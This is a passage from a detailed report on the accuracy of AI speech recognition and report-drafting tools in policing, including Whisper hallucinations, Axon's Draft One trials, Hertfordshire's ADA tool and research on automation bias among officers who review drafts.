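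The design of the recogniser also matters. On the same city sounds, Conformer-CTC wrote text for only 13.52% of clips. This kind of recogniser labels each short slice of sound, and one of the labels is a blank, so it relies less on the words it has already produced.

Developers can also reduce inventions in Whisper itself. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted the model's internal activity as it processed each recording. This cut large-v3's rate of inventions from 86.88% to 27.33% on their test set, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a retrained version that produced no harmful inventions on the recordings Koenecke and colleagues had flagged, although it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*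 (2026) points out that developers have trained other recognisers, such as Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts, and these may still have the older fault.

These percentages show that the result depends heavily on the recogniser, its version and the amount of silence and noise. None of them is an error rate for police recordings, so a police force would need to test the exact product it buys on its own recordings.

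### Noise, accents and small words

Body cameras record traffic, radios, wind and several people talking at once. The ACLU of Oregon cites customer reports that Axon's drafting product did worse in loud places, during unrelated conversations, and with long interviews, pursuits and traffic accidents.

Speech recognisers are particularly prone to mishearing names and numbers because the surrounding words give little help. If a recogniser misses part of "He got into the car", grammar and context suggest the rest, but they give no clue to a missing character in a number plate. Officers in Lafayette, Indiana, tested another Axon product, Form One, for seven months. According to emails that Forbes obtained and Techdirt quotes, it got names and plates wrong even when someone had stated them clearly on camera. One wrong character in a plate could lead an officer to another driver's record.

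Researchers know less about the effect of accents and dialects. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in 4 of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. In one, a woman was describing her mother's death, and Whisper inserted "My wife, whom I loved so much." The researchers found no pattern in when this happened and doubted that the dialect was the cause. Koenecke and colleagues found no significant difference by race in how often Whisper invented text, but only 27 of their 437 speakers were African American, too few to rule out a difference. They expect Whisper could invent more text for non-native speakers if those speakers pause more.

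Axon says its own studies of Draft One found no statistically significant racial difference in completeness, consistency or the severity of word choice. The company promised a fuller report in April 2024, but the Park Record said in *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) that it could not find one. Without the sample sizes, readers cannot judge how large a difference those studies could have missed.

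Even a recogniser with excellent overall accuracy can make a serious error. Developers usually report the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate is the number of words the recogniser replaced, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words actually spoken. Leaving out one word in a 1,000-word interview gives a rate of 0.1%, whether the word is "um" or "not". The falsely reported threat in the Australian test of Draft One could have begun this way, if the recogniser missed the "no" in "no threats or anything like that", the words that Fradella and White quote. A language model could also have produced the same false sentence from a correct transcript. The two errors would need different remedies, but an officer couldn't tell from the draft alone which had occurred.

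### Who said what

Diarisation software assigns words to speakers by comparing the voices in short stretches of the recording, grouping the stretches that sound alike and labelling each group, for example "Speaker 1". This is difficult when people interrupt each other, two voices are similar, or one person is much further from the microphone.

A wrong speaker label can affect a case even when every word is transcribed correctly. Suppose an officer asks "You hit him first?" and the suspect says nothing. If the software assigns the question to the suspect and drops the question mark, the transcript will contain what looks like an admission. An officer who later reads only the transcript has no particular reason to doubt it.

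A plain transcript that assigns words to the right speaker can still mislead because it omits tone of voice. Westword (2025), a Denver newspaper, asks how software would distinguish a suspect who says "yeah" to show that he is listening from one who is admitting an allegation. It adds that a model might take a sarcastic "Yeah right, I killed him" literally. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) raises the same concern about slang and metaphor in a tense traffic stop. These are predictions rather than documented cases.

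Some systems send the transcript through a language model for correction. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, explain that such a model can fix spelling and grammar or revise which speaker said what. This often helps, because the model can use the rest of the conversation to work out an unclear word. But it can also hide errors that a reader would otherwise notice. Koenecke and colleagues note that a reader who sees "orchestra violence" can easily guess that the speaker said "orchestra violins". If the recogniser instead produces nonsense where a witness named an object in a man's hand, a correcting model might write "knife" because it fits the sentence, and a careful reader would no longer see a reason to check the recording.

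### The officer who became a frog

Software that writes police reports can treat background sound as part of the events. In December 2025 the local television station FOX 13 reported that an AI-written police report from Heber City, Utah, had claimed an officer turned into a frog. In the station's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, Sergeant Rick Keel said the software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, a Disney film playing in the background.

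Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog Is Making Utah Streets 'Safer'* (2026) and Sims's *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer turning into a frog* both attribute the frog to Draft One. FOX 13 does not name the product responsible, but says the department was testing both Draft One and Code Four, a cheaper rival from a startup.

MotorBiscuit places the frog in a traffic stop that police staged for reporters. But according to FOX 13's own account, police staged the stop after the frog report, to see whether the software would write something odd again. It produced a fairly normal draft that still needed corrections. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) also places the film at a police scene. Sims adds that the officer editing the draft caught the error before submitting it.

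The Park Record has an earlier version of the story. Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, told the city council in late October about a report from the police in West Jordan, where his son-in-law works. In that report, an officer turned into a frog and a magic book granted wishes. Sever thought something like *Harry Potter* had been on television. Heber City began its own trial only around the start of November. The two departments may have had similar errors, or people may have attributed one department's error to the other.

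In either version, the recogniser may have transcribed the film correctly. The error came later, when software turned fictional dialogue into an account of what happened to the officer. Anyone reading about a frog will notice the mistake. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the draft might have included a gun or a threat, which would not look out of place in a police report.

### What the microphone misses

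Draft One uses only the spoken dialogue, not the video, according to EFF (2025). A bruise, a knife on a kitchen table or a hand moving towards a pocket will therefore be missing from the draft unless somebody mentions it. The draft may accurately report what people said during a fight but omit the physical violence.

Axon says it chose audio because it usually gives a more complete account. Its representative told ASIS International, a security-industry association, that in a typical minor incident the crime is over and the suspect may have left, so the officer mostly interviews victims and witnesses. This argument is reasonable for a burglary that someone reports the next morning, but much weaker for a struggle, a chase or a shooting, in which the important events may take seconds and nobody describes them.

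Officers can compensate by narrating what they see, which the US Justice Department's COPS Office described in January 2025 as advice to users of these tools. But an officer in a struggle may be unable to narrate, and narration can also be inaccurate. If an officer shouts "Stop resisting", the microphone records the words whether or not the person is resisting, and a model without the video cannot check them against what happened.

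Draft One also inserts prompts for missing details. In a demonstration that the Park Record describes, the prompts were for a suspect's appearance and the condition of the scene. Software can prompt for a suspect's description because most reports need one. It has much less basis for a prompt about a particular event that made no sound, such as a second man leaving through the back door.

Users told the COPS Office that transcription also captures speech an officer did not notice or does not remember. This makes the account of the conversation fuller but can create a problem in a first-person report. If a bystander says "He's got a gun" and the officer doesn't hear it, those words cannot have been a reason for the officer to use force. Police1 quotes the police lawyer Eric Atstupenas making the broader point that the language model "was not there, only the officer was."

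Video would fill some of these gaps. The Park Record reports that Code Four uses both sound and pictures. Calder and colleagues describe how a model could caption frames from a body camera and then judge the importance of each one. But the model might caption a phone as a gun or leave out a crucial frame. David Ferguson, who heads the Utah Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told the Park Record he was concerned that such software could misread people's faces and body language, especially in minority communities.

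### Translated and softened words

Heber City's officers also use their body cameras to translate during traffic stops. After an officer double-taps the camera, it repeats the driver's Spanish in English and the officer's English in Spanish. KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026) reports Chief Sever's view that investigations, interviews and complex events still require professional translators. That boundary is hard to maintain because a single answer can turn a traffic stop into an investigation.

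The recording then contains both the driver's words and the machine's English translation. If a drafting tool quotes the translation, the report will attribute to the driver a sentence the driver never spoke. A mistranslated tense could turn "I used to carry a knife" into "I carry a knife". A draft can also omit the person's speech, as in one described by the COPS Office that contained no dialogue for a person who did not speak English.

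A speech recogniser may switch languages even when it isn't translating. Koenecke and colleagues set Whisper to English but found that it sometimes wrote in other languages. One transcript correctly recorded a speaker's Ukrainian, but another consisted of repeated Chinese phrases unrelated to the recording and ended by thanking the audience for watching.

Safety training could also alter quotations. Developers train chatbots to limit abusive, violent and sexual content, so a model might soften a slur, summarise an explicit account or decline to write it. A prosecutor who reads "He made a threatening remark" instead of "I'll kill you tonight" may misjudge how serious the threat was. It is unclear how often this happens in police drafts.

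### When the model looks something up

Retrieval tools start from stored text rather than sound. To find relevant documents, the software often converts the question and each document into lists of numbers, which are closer together when the texts are more alike. The model's answer usually links to the documents the search returned. Errors can arise if the search returns the wrong document or the model misinterprets the text.

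In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three legal research products that worked this way, two from Thomson Reuters and one from LexisNexis. Both companies had made strong claims about avoiding hallucinations. The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test so that they could not later choose questions to suit the result. Eighty were general legal questions, 70 depended on a place or a date, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise.

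They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or "misgrounded", meaning that it cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

By this definition, the three products hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. These figures are for products from early 2024, and models have improved so much since then that the figures are a poor guide to how often a current product fails. The individual errors still show where retrieval can go wrong.

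In one example, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. It named a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, which another judge had decided, and linked to a genuine document. The researchers think the search matched the word "judge", which appeared nine times in the document, and the name of the plaintiff, William Luther.

A police search could merge two people in the same way. If two men called Daniel Price have lived on the same street, a search for one may fetch reports about both, and the model may summarise them as one man's history. Calder and colleagues expect police to use language models to summarise intelligence reports and to find passages in different witness statements that support each other. To match those passages, the model has to work out whether "the tall man" in one statement is "the man in the red jacket" in another.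 If it guesses wrongly, its summary may misidentify someone even if every quotation is accurate.

Outdated sources cause a different error. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It linked to a later case that was still valid and that described *Casey*. Heber City's officers have a tool that searches and summarises policy manuals and government codes, and Calder and colleagues suggest a similar one for the rules on police powers in England and Wales. Such a tool could give an officer at the roadside an accurate summary of a rule that no longer applies.

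Sometimes the search succeeds and the model misreports what it found, or adds to it. Westlaw's product invented a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules stating that certain deadlines were jurisdictional, meaning that a court could not waive them. Magesh and colleagues consider errors with real citations potentially more dangerous than wholly invented cases, because they are harder to spot. A lawyer can discover that a case doesn't exist with one search, but checking whether a real source supports a claim requires reading it, judging its authority and comparing it with the claim.

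The legal products at least searched collections that professional publishers maintain. A chatbot with web access may fetch a rumour, a joke or a careless retelling and present it as fact. For example, an officer who asked a chatbot which product generated the Heber City report in which a policeman turned into a frog might get the answer "Draft One", with links to Techdirt and Sims. Both pages do name Draft One, so the citations would pass a check. The officer would have to go back to FOX 13's original report to learn that the product is uncertain.

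## What tests of AI-drafted police reports and witness statements have found

Officers are supposed to correct an AI draft before filing it, so an error in a draft does not always reach the case file. Researchers have timed officers, asked supervisors and other experts to rate finished reports, and compared AI-written witness statements with ones officers wrote. Most of these tests involve Axon's Draft One.

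### How Draft One turns a recording into a report

Once the body-camera footage reaches Axon's evidence storage, the officer enters a few details, such as the type and seriousness of the incident and whether police made an arrest. The software then transcribes the audio and sends the transcript, with detailed instructions, to a language model, which writes the narrative.

Accounts differ on whether the details an officer enters affect the draft. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) write in *No Man's Hand* that the model uses both the transcript and the details. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Axon, describe what appears to be the same product in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*, but write that the draft reflects only the transcript. The difference matters because a label such as "felony assault" in the prompt might lead the model towards the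 usual wording of assault reports.

Draft One marks missing details with prompts in square brackets that begin with the word INSERT. Axon has published a sample draft about a driver speeding near a school, with seven prompts for details such as how the officer measured the speed, why the driver got a warning instead of a ticket, and anything that happened after the recording ended. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, the officer must edit every prompt before going on to the next step, and must then sign the draft with a full name. Axon says the software can also insert deliberate errors for the officer to find and require a certain amount of the officer's own writing. After signing, the officer copies the text into the department's records system. EFF found that the original draft disappears when the window closes.

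The gaps mark missing information but not incorrect statements. In the sample draft, an officer could fill all seven and still leave an incorrect speed limit in the first paragraph.

Axon also tries to prevent invention by turning down the "creativity dial", as its product manager Noah Spitzer-Williams put it to Fortune. He probably meant the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. A low temperature reduces random embellishment, but it does not help when the most likely word is false, for instance because the speech recogniser mistranscribed the witness.

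Draft One's main rivals use different inputs. One Truleo tool turns an officer's voicemail into a report, according to Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*. Code Four uses both video and audio.

There is much less evidence about Code Four and Truleo. Sims reports that one of the officers testing Code Four in Heber City estimated that it saved him six to eight hours a week. A curriculum vitae at Arizona State University lists a $501,238 evaluation of Truleo in three Arizona police departments in 2024 and 2025, funded by the foundation Arnold Ventures. The evaluation's title refers to Truleo's automated review of body-camera footage, which checks how officers behave, so it may not have covered the accuracy of drafted reports.

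### Whether officers finish sooner

When Axon launched Draft One in 2024, it publicised an officer's statement that colleagues using the tool spent 82% less time on reports. The police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, was considering the tool, and Adams and colleagues tested whether it saved time there. One of the five researchers worked for the department.

The researchers randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to watch a 17-minute training video and use Draft One, and 43 to write reports as usual. The department's records system logged when officers opened each report and when they submitted it for approval. The researchers registered their analysis plan beforehand, which prevented them from choosing a method based on its results.

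Across 755 reports, writing times did not differ significantly between the Draft One group and the other group. A second comparison, of 6,084 reports from a full year, tested whether writing times changed differently in the two groups and also found no effect.

The trial was large enough to rule out a saving close to the advertised 82%. Manchester's reports had previously taken 55 minutes on average, so a reduction of that size would have brought them down to about 10. The researchers had planned for enough reports to detect a saving of 10 minutes, but the trial could have missed a smaller one. Their calculation also treated the reports as independent, although reports by the same officer tend to be alike, which makes a trial less precise. The officers were new to the tool, and the version they used ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

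In a survey after the trial, Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Writing at the speed of hype*, found that 48% of the officers who had used Draft One nevertheless thought it had saved them time. Officers who had not used it had similar opinions of its usefulness, which suggests that using it had little effect on those opinions. Adams said on Just Science's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast with US Justice Department funding, that the officers who reported a saving were wrong. The trial does not quite show that, because the average saving could be zero even if some officers saved time and others lost it.

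Police departments' own figures are more favourable. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports in Fort Collins, Colorado, took 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 without it. Kulkarni and colleagues give an average saving of 22 minutes per report, or 42%, but they rely on what users told them. In Fort Collins, officers may have used the tool mainly for simple incidents, which are quicker to write up anyway. Random assignment in Manchester largely removed that problem.

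Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. The deputy chief said it had not saved as much time as the department hoped, partly because officers needed time to review the drafts, according to EFF. In Lafayette's test of Axon's Form One, an officer said that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes because of the corrections, DonanımHaber reports.

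It would be good for accuracy if officers used the time they saved on typing to check reports carefully. The Manchester trial cannot show whether they did, because the records system logged only when each report was started and finished.

### How readers rate the reports

Axon presents its own study, *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, as evidence for its product. The company took reports from customers who had agreed to share data for product development and filtered them by length and type of incident. This left 59 reports that officers had written alone and 59 that officers had produced by editing a Draft One draft.

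Axon recruited 24 outside experts in law enforcement, criminal law, and equity and inclusion. They did not know which reports involved AI. Two experts read each report and scored it from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) on five qualities, with these average results:

| Quality | Officer alone | With Draft One |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
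| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |

Only the differences in terminology and coherence were statistically significant. Much of the improvement came from fewer bad reports. The experts gave officers' own reports one of the two lowest coherence scores in 19 of 118 ratings, compared with 8 of 118 for Draft One reports.

The five qualities the experts rated did not include accuracy, and the experts did not compare the reports with recordings. A report with an invented threat could have scored 5 for completeness and coherence. These scores therefore cannot establish Axon's claim, made in its summary, that careful calibration of the product ensures "factual and reliable" narratives.

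Axon also counted how often reports described suspects with very active words such as "run". Officers' own reports used more of these words than Draft One's did, and Axon suggests that the milder wording may better protect the presumption of innocence. But if the suspect did run, a draft that says he walked is less accurate.

Another weakness of the design is that Axon did not assign the tool at random. Officers who chose to use Draft One may have been better writers or had easier incidents. The sample is also smaller than some accounts suggest. Axon analysed only 59 reports of each kind. Kulkarni and colleagues report the same scores but describe 113 pairs of reports, which seems to be the number of ratings.

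In 2026, Adams and other researchers ran an independent experiment on the quality of 80 reports from a randomised trial. According to the ACLU, officers had used Draft One for 20 of them. The 92 reviewers held the rank of sergeant or higher and had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. They made 354 assessments, or about four per report. The researchers call the experiment triple-blind, which usually means that the participants, assessors and analysts do not know which cases belong to which group.

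The reviewers' scores for overall quality showed no reliable difference between the two kinds of report, but their accuracy scores were lower for the AI-assisted reports (p = 0.038). If the tool had no effect on the ratings, a difference at least this large would appear in about 4% of such experiments. Adams estimates that using the tool moved a typical report from the 50th percentile for perceived accuracy to about the 36th.

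The reviewers scored six qualities, and the AI-assisted reports did worse on all of them, though most of the differences were too small to be statistically significant individually. If AI made no difference and the six scores were independent, all six differences would go in the same direction about 3% of the time. But the scores are unlikely to be independent, because a reviewer who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several qualities at once. Testing six qualities also makes a false positive more likely. If the tests were independent and AI had no effect, at least one would reach the usual 5% threshold about a quarter of the time. The lower accuracy rating therefore needs to be confirmed in a larger experiment.

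The reviewers rated how accurate the reports seemed, not whether they agreed with the recordings. A reader may doubt a report because its times conflict or because it is vague about who did what, but a plausible invention gives no such clue. The real difference in accuracy could therefore be larger or smaller than the difference in ratings, or could favour AI.

The ratings also did not change the reviewers' decisions. They approved about 22% of the reports in each group, and they guessed which reports involved AI no better than chance. The equal approval rates are evidence against the ACLU's conclusion that experienced police managers recognise AI-assisted reports as a step backwards, because a supervisor who has some doubts about a report but approves it anyway has not stopped an error.

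In the Manchester survey, by contrast, supervisors thought Draft One had noticeably improved the quality and completeness of reports. They knew the department was trying out an AI tool. The two groups answered different questions, so their results are not directly comparable, but the difference is a reason to trust blind ratings more than impressions from a pilot.

A computer analysis of the text in the 2026 experiment also found that the AI-assisted reports had longer words and were harder to read. Axon's experts had found Draft One reports more coherent. Both findings may be correct, because a report can be grammatical and well organised but still more complicated than it needs to be.

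### Invented details in witness statements

The most detailed published examples of fabrication come from ADA (Anathem Digital Assistant), a British tool that Hertfordshire Constabulary tested in domestic abuse cases. An officer interviews the victim over a video link, and ADA transcribes the audio and drafts a witness statement in two or three minutes. It also drafts a risk assessment and handover summaries. The officer checks the statement and agrees a final version with the victim, who signs it electronically.

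Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, of the Open University, evaluated the first version between December 2024 and March 2025, while the force had paused the project. They interviewed three officers who had used ADA, other staff and a representative of the developer. They also analysed 14 statements drafted by ADA and 8 written by officers. All the statements came from test interviews and a few closed cases, not live prosecutions.

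ADA's users kept a log of errors during development. In one draft, ADA had the witness say "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although nobody had described the woman in the interview. Another described a man as tall and stocky with a known history of violence, none of which was in the interview. A third dated a threat to about two weeks earlier, at around 18:00, but the witness had not given a time.

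In one case, ADA wrote that the weather had been clear and that nothing had blocked the witness's view of two people outside a house, though the witness had mentioned neither. Statements in England and Wales often describe viewing conditions because courts weigh them when an identification is disputed, so the model probably supplied a typical sentence. A lawyer reading the statement would think the identification was stronger than it was.

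These examples show what kinds of detail a model can invent, but not how often, because users recorded the errors they noticed and the evaluation does not give the number of drafts they checked. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird report that the developers largely removed such inventions as the work went on, although some early fixes caused new problems. They thought the greatest remaining risk was subtle errors and omissions, which an officer might miss under time pressure.

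Passages that ADA and an officer wrote from the same interview also differed. In the officer's version, the man knocked the phone out of the victim's hand as she called 999, while in ADA's version he took the phone and ended the call. The officer wrote that the man put his hands around her neck but did not squeeze, while ADA wrote that he assaulted her by "attempting to strangle" her. The officer gave a date for each incident, and ADA wrote "a Sunday morning" and "a particular Saturday night". ADA also attributed the attack to the man's anger that she had locked her phone. In the officer's account, the man became aggressive when she refused him money, and he then tried to take the phone.

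Differences like these could affect the choice of charge. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird did not publish the corresponding part of the interview, so readers cannot tell whether ADA was wrong each time. The officer may have misremembered what happened to the phone, or the victim may have described it in two ways.

Calder and colleagues criticise the evaluation for comparing AI and human documents that did not come from the same data. This is true of most of the sample, but the evaluators also put a few old interviews through ADA. The passages above come from those interviews, and these comparisons are more informative than the averages.

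The averages mainly describe style. ADA's statements had fewer than half as many grammatical errors as the officers' statements, but they were harder to read and closer to academic prose. One officer noticed the word "insidious" in a statement by a victim who had not used it. A defence lawyer could use a word like that to question whether the account is the victim's own. ADA also included irrelevant people, such as a victim's new partner, and sometimes put events in a confusing order.

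In the force's data, ADA appeared to add work. In cases that became investigations, the call took 6 minutes longer and the paperwork 48 minutes longer. For calls that did not involve a crime, the increases were 2 and 12 minutes. The combined average increase was 18.5 minutes per incident.

Adams, in a summary that the ACLU quotes, cites the 18.5 minutes as evidence against vendors' claims of efficiency. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Walley and Glasspoole-Bird had too few incidents with ADA to draw firm conclusions about time and describe the evidence on productivity as inconclusive. Officers were also still helping to develop the software. An officer with dyslexia reported saving a huge amount of time, while others found that correcting a disjointed statement took longer than writing one themselves. A second version was ready for testing when the evaluation ended, and it may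 perform quite differently.

Both ADA and Draft One may do better on simple cases. ADA's users said it had particular trouble when a victim mentioned many people and places. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief in Fairfax County, Virginia, made a similar point on the *Just Science* podcast, distinguishing a short patrol encounter from a detective's full interview. The Manchester trial involved only patrol officers, so its results may not apply to detectives.

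### How many errors officers make without AI

An error rate for AI-assisted reports would mean little without one for reports that officers write themselves, because officers also forget things, mishear people and put events in the wrong order.

In *Body-Worn Cameras Improve Law Enforcement Officer Report Writing Accuracy*, Dawes, Heegaard and colleagues measured some of these errors. Eleven officers from the Phoenix area climbed four flights of stairs to a staged domestic dispute, where they had to restrain a dummy representing the suspect. They then dealt with a staged traffic stop and a staged theft, which the researchers included as distractions. Each officer then wrote a report on the domestic dispute from memory, watched the body-camera recording and corrected the report.

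On average, the officers corrected about nine errors per report, of which 2.63 were minor, 5.4 moderate and 0.9 major. A wrong description of a person counted as minor, putting uses of force in the wrong order as moderate, and leaving out a use of force as major. Across all the reports, 21 of the errors involved miscounting, misordering or omitting force, warnings, compliance or other important details.

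These numbers probably overstate the errors in an ordinary report, because the researchers designed the incident to be stressful and confusing. They also leave out errors that officers didn't notice on the recording. TASER International (now Axon) paid for the study, and several of the researchers had financial ties to the company. It sold body cameras, so it had an interest in showing that recordings improve reports.

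Still, the study shows that a report written from memory is a low standard for AI to meet. Draft One works from a transcript, which gives it an advantage in recording what people said. It would be fairer to compare it with officers who write their reports after watching the video, as many can now do.

Human and AI errors may also differ in kind. Unlike a model, an officer who was there can say in court what he remembers and how sure he is. However, Dawes and colleagues cite research showing that people fill gaps in their memory with what usually happens in similar situations, which resembles the way ADA supplied clear weather.

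The scale in the Phoenix study also shows why counting errors isn't enough. On that scale, ADA's invented description of a woman would be a minor error, but it could be the most important sentence in the statement if the case depended on who she was. A useful study would therefore need to count material errors, meaning those that could affect a decision in the case.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured how often AI-assisted reports contain material errors when officers file them. To do so, researchers would need to compare each factual statement in a random sample of filed reports with the recording, and do the same for reports that officers wrote without AI, preferably after assigning the tool at random. The people checking the reports should not know which ones involved AI, and they would need a separate category for statements that the recording cannot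 settle, such as what an officer saw outside the camera's view.

The researchers would also need the original drafts to tell whether the model or the officer introduced an error, and how many of the model's errors the officer removed. Draft One discards its drafts, which makes this harder.

The samples so far would be too small to compare error rates reliably, even if someone had checked the reports for errors. If 5% of AI-assisted reports contained a material error, a sample of 20, the number in the 2026 experiment, would have about a 36% chance of containing none. To reliably distinguish a 5% error rate for officers from a 10% rate for AI, a study would need roughly 430 reports of each kind. The Manchester trial came close to that size, with 755 reports in total, but it measured only time.

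## Why officers and supervisors miss errors in a fluent draft

An officer who reviews an AI draft may miss its errors, even though the officer was usually at the scene and often has a recording to check the draft against. Research on other machines suggests that people often miss such errors. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, without adequate checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users may overlook signs of an error or assume that the machine's judgement is better than their own. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the users are.

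### Wrong instructions and missing warnings

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong statement or instruction, as when an officer leaves an invented threat in a draft. In an omission error, a person fails to notice something because the machine did not report it, as when an officer doesn't notice that the draft leaves out a second suspect.

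Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds in an experiment published in 1999. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges, and press a button in response to certain events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but said that the map and gauges were always right.

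The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. In *Automation*, her report to NASA on the research, Skitka writes that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events (about 41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aid also gave six instructions that contradicted the instruments, and the students using it followed an average of 3.92 of them (about 65%).

Even so, the students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of the 100 compared with 84 for the others, because the aid was usually right. A drafting tool could similarly improve most reports while introducing errors that officers would not have made on their own.

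Professional pilots also made commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although they could have checked five other indicators of fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. They knew the right procedure but had not followed it, so officers may also fail to check their drafts even when they know they should.

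Flying is very different from reviewing a report. The students had about ten seconds to respond to a gauge, whereas an officer can reread a sentence as often as necessary. The experiment is more relevant to what officers notice at the scene. Officers who expect the software to capture a conversation may listen less closely or take fewer notes, leaving them with less to compare with the draft.

### Experiments with AI suggestions

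Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Participants believed an AI had suggested the figures, but the researchers had written them to control the errors. Participants caught 82% of slips such as a wrong digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of errors when they had to apply the rules for what counted as a company's emissions.

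A wrong number plate resembles the first kind of error if the officer has the correct one to compare it with. The phrase "attempting to strangle", in a draft by the British tool ADA, is closer to the last kind. A reviewer would have to decide whether those words fit what the victim had described, which takes more than comparing characters.

Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones, so the errors did not generally make them slow down. People with favourable attitudes towards AI also caught fewer errors than sceptics. That could matter for police, since Kulkarni and colleagues report that users gave drafts from Axon's system an average rating of 4.46 out of 5. The drafts may deserve the rating, but satisfied users may also check them less.

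Shaw and Nave, in *Tri-System Theory of Cognition*, studied how people reason with an AI assistant that is sometimes wrong. Across 1,372 participants, people accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Using the assistant also raised participants' confidence, even when they had made errors.

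Training does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which doctors trained in AI received either erroneous or error-free advice from a language model. They could choose whether to use the model. The medical newsletter AI-Rx reports that the doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% and that the others scored 14 percentage points lower. Both groups had access to AI advice, so the trial measured the harm from bad advice, not from "AI exposure" as the newsletter says, and it cannot show whether doctors would do better without AI.

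None of these experiments tested whether fluent writing makes automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern but found no study that tested it directly. Researchers could test it by giving officers the same errors in polished and clumsy drafts and counting how many they catch in each.

### Why checking takes so long

Unlike a spelling mistake, an invented detail may look like any other sentence on the page. A reader could not tell from ADA's sentence about clear weather, for example, that the witness had never mentioned the weather. The officer would have to return to the interview to find out.

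Showing that a witness never said something is harder than confirming that they did. An officer can confirm a quotation by finding the moment when the witness said it, but has to go through the whole interview to establish that the witness never mentioned, for example, the weather. Searching the transcript is faster, but the transcript may contain words that nobody spoke.

To find an omission, the officer has to notice something in the recording, or remember something from the scene, that is missing from the draft. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes medical notes from conversations, points out that omissions may be particularly hard to find because the reader must recognise what is absent.

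A full check can use up the time that the software was supposed to save, as EFF reported from Anchorage. Axon's users estimated that they saved 22 minutes per report, which an officer would lose by playing a 22-minute recording in full.

In *Your officers are already using AI for reports*, Dowd (2026), a retired New Jersey police chief, describes the pressure on an officer who has made an arrest and, at two in the morning, has a sergeant waiting for the paperwork before the shift can end. His account is based on experience rather than measurement, but an officer in that position can read a draft in a couple of minutes and will probably be reluctant to spend another half hour checking it against the recording.

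More time might not be enough for officers and supervisors to catch these errors. Shaw and Nave found that accurate AI answers partly offset the effects of time pressure, while faulty answers lowered accuracy with or without it.

People may also flag fewer errors when they have to correct them. Beck and colleagues required some participants to enter the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. These participants marked fewer suggestions as wrong than the others did. They missed more real errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse. For an officer, the extra work could be much greater. If a draft says a threat was made at 18:00 and the officer is unsure, finding the right time may mean replaying the interview or calling the witness, whereas accepting 18:00 takes no effort.

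A supervisor has even less to go on, because the supervisor has no memory of the events. Dowd gives the example of a sergeant who reads a polished account of a traffic stop that vaguely describes the driver's "nervous behavior". The sergeant has to play the body-camera footage to learn that the officer had noted shaking hands and glances towards the centre console. Dowd also advises supervisors to look for sudden changes in an officer's writing style, but this may not help much, because the 92 supervisors in the 2026 experiment identified AI-assisted reports no better than chance.

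A second person does not necessarily reduce automation bias either. Skitka describes a later experiment with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. One member of each pair operated the simulator, and the other helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems. The pairs made as many commission and omission errors as the students working alone. A sergeant who approves reports between other duties may be in a similar position to the student doing multiplication problems.

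### How reading a draft can change memory

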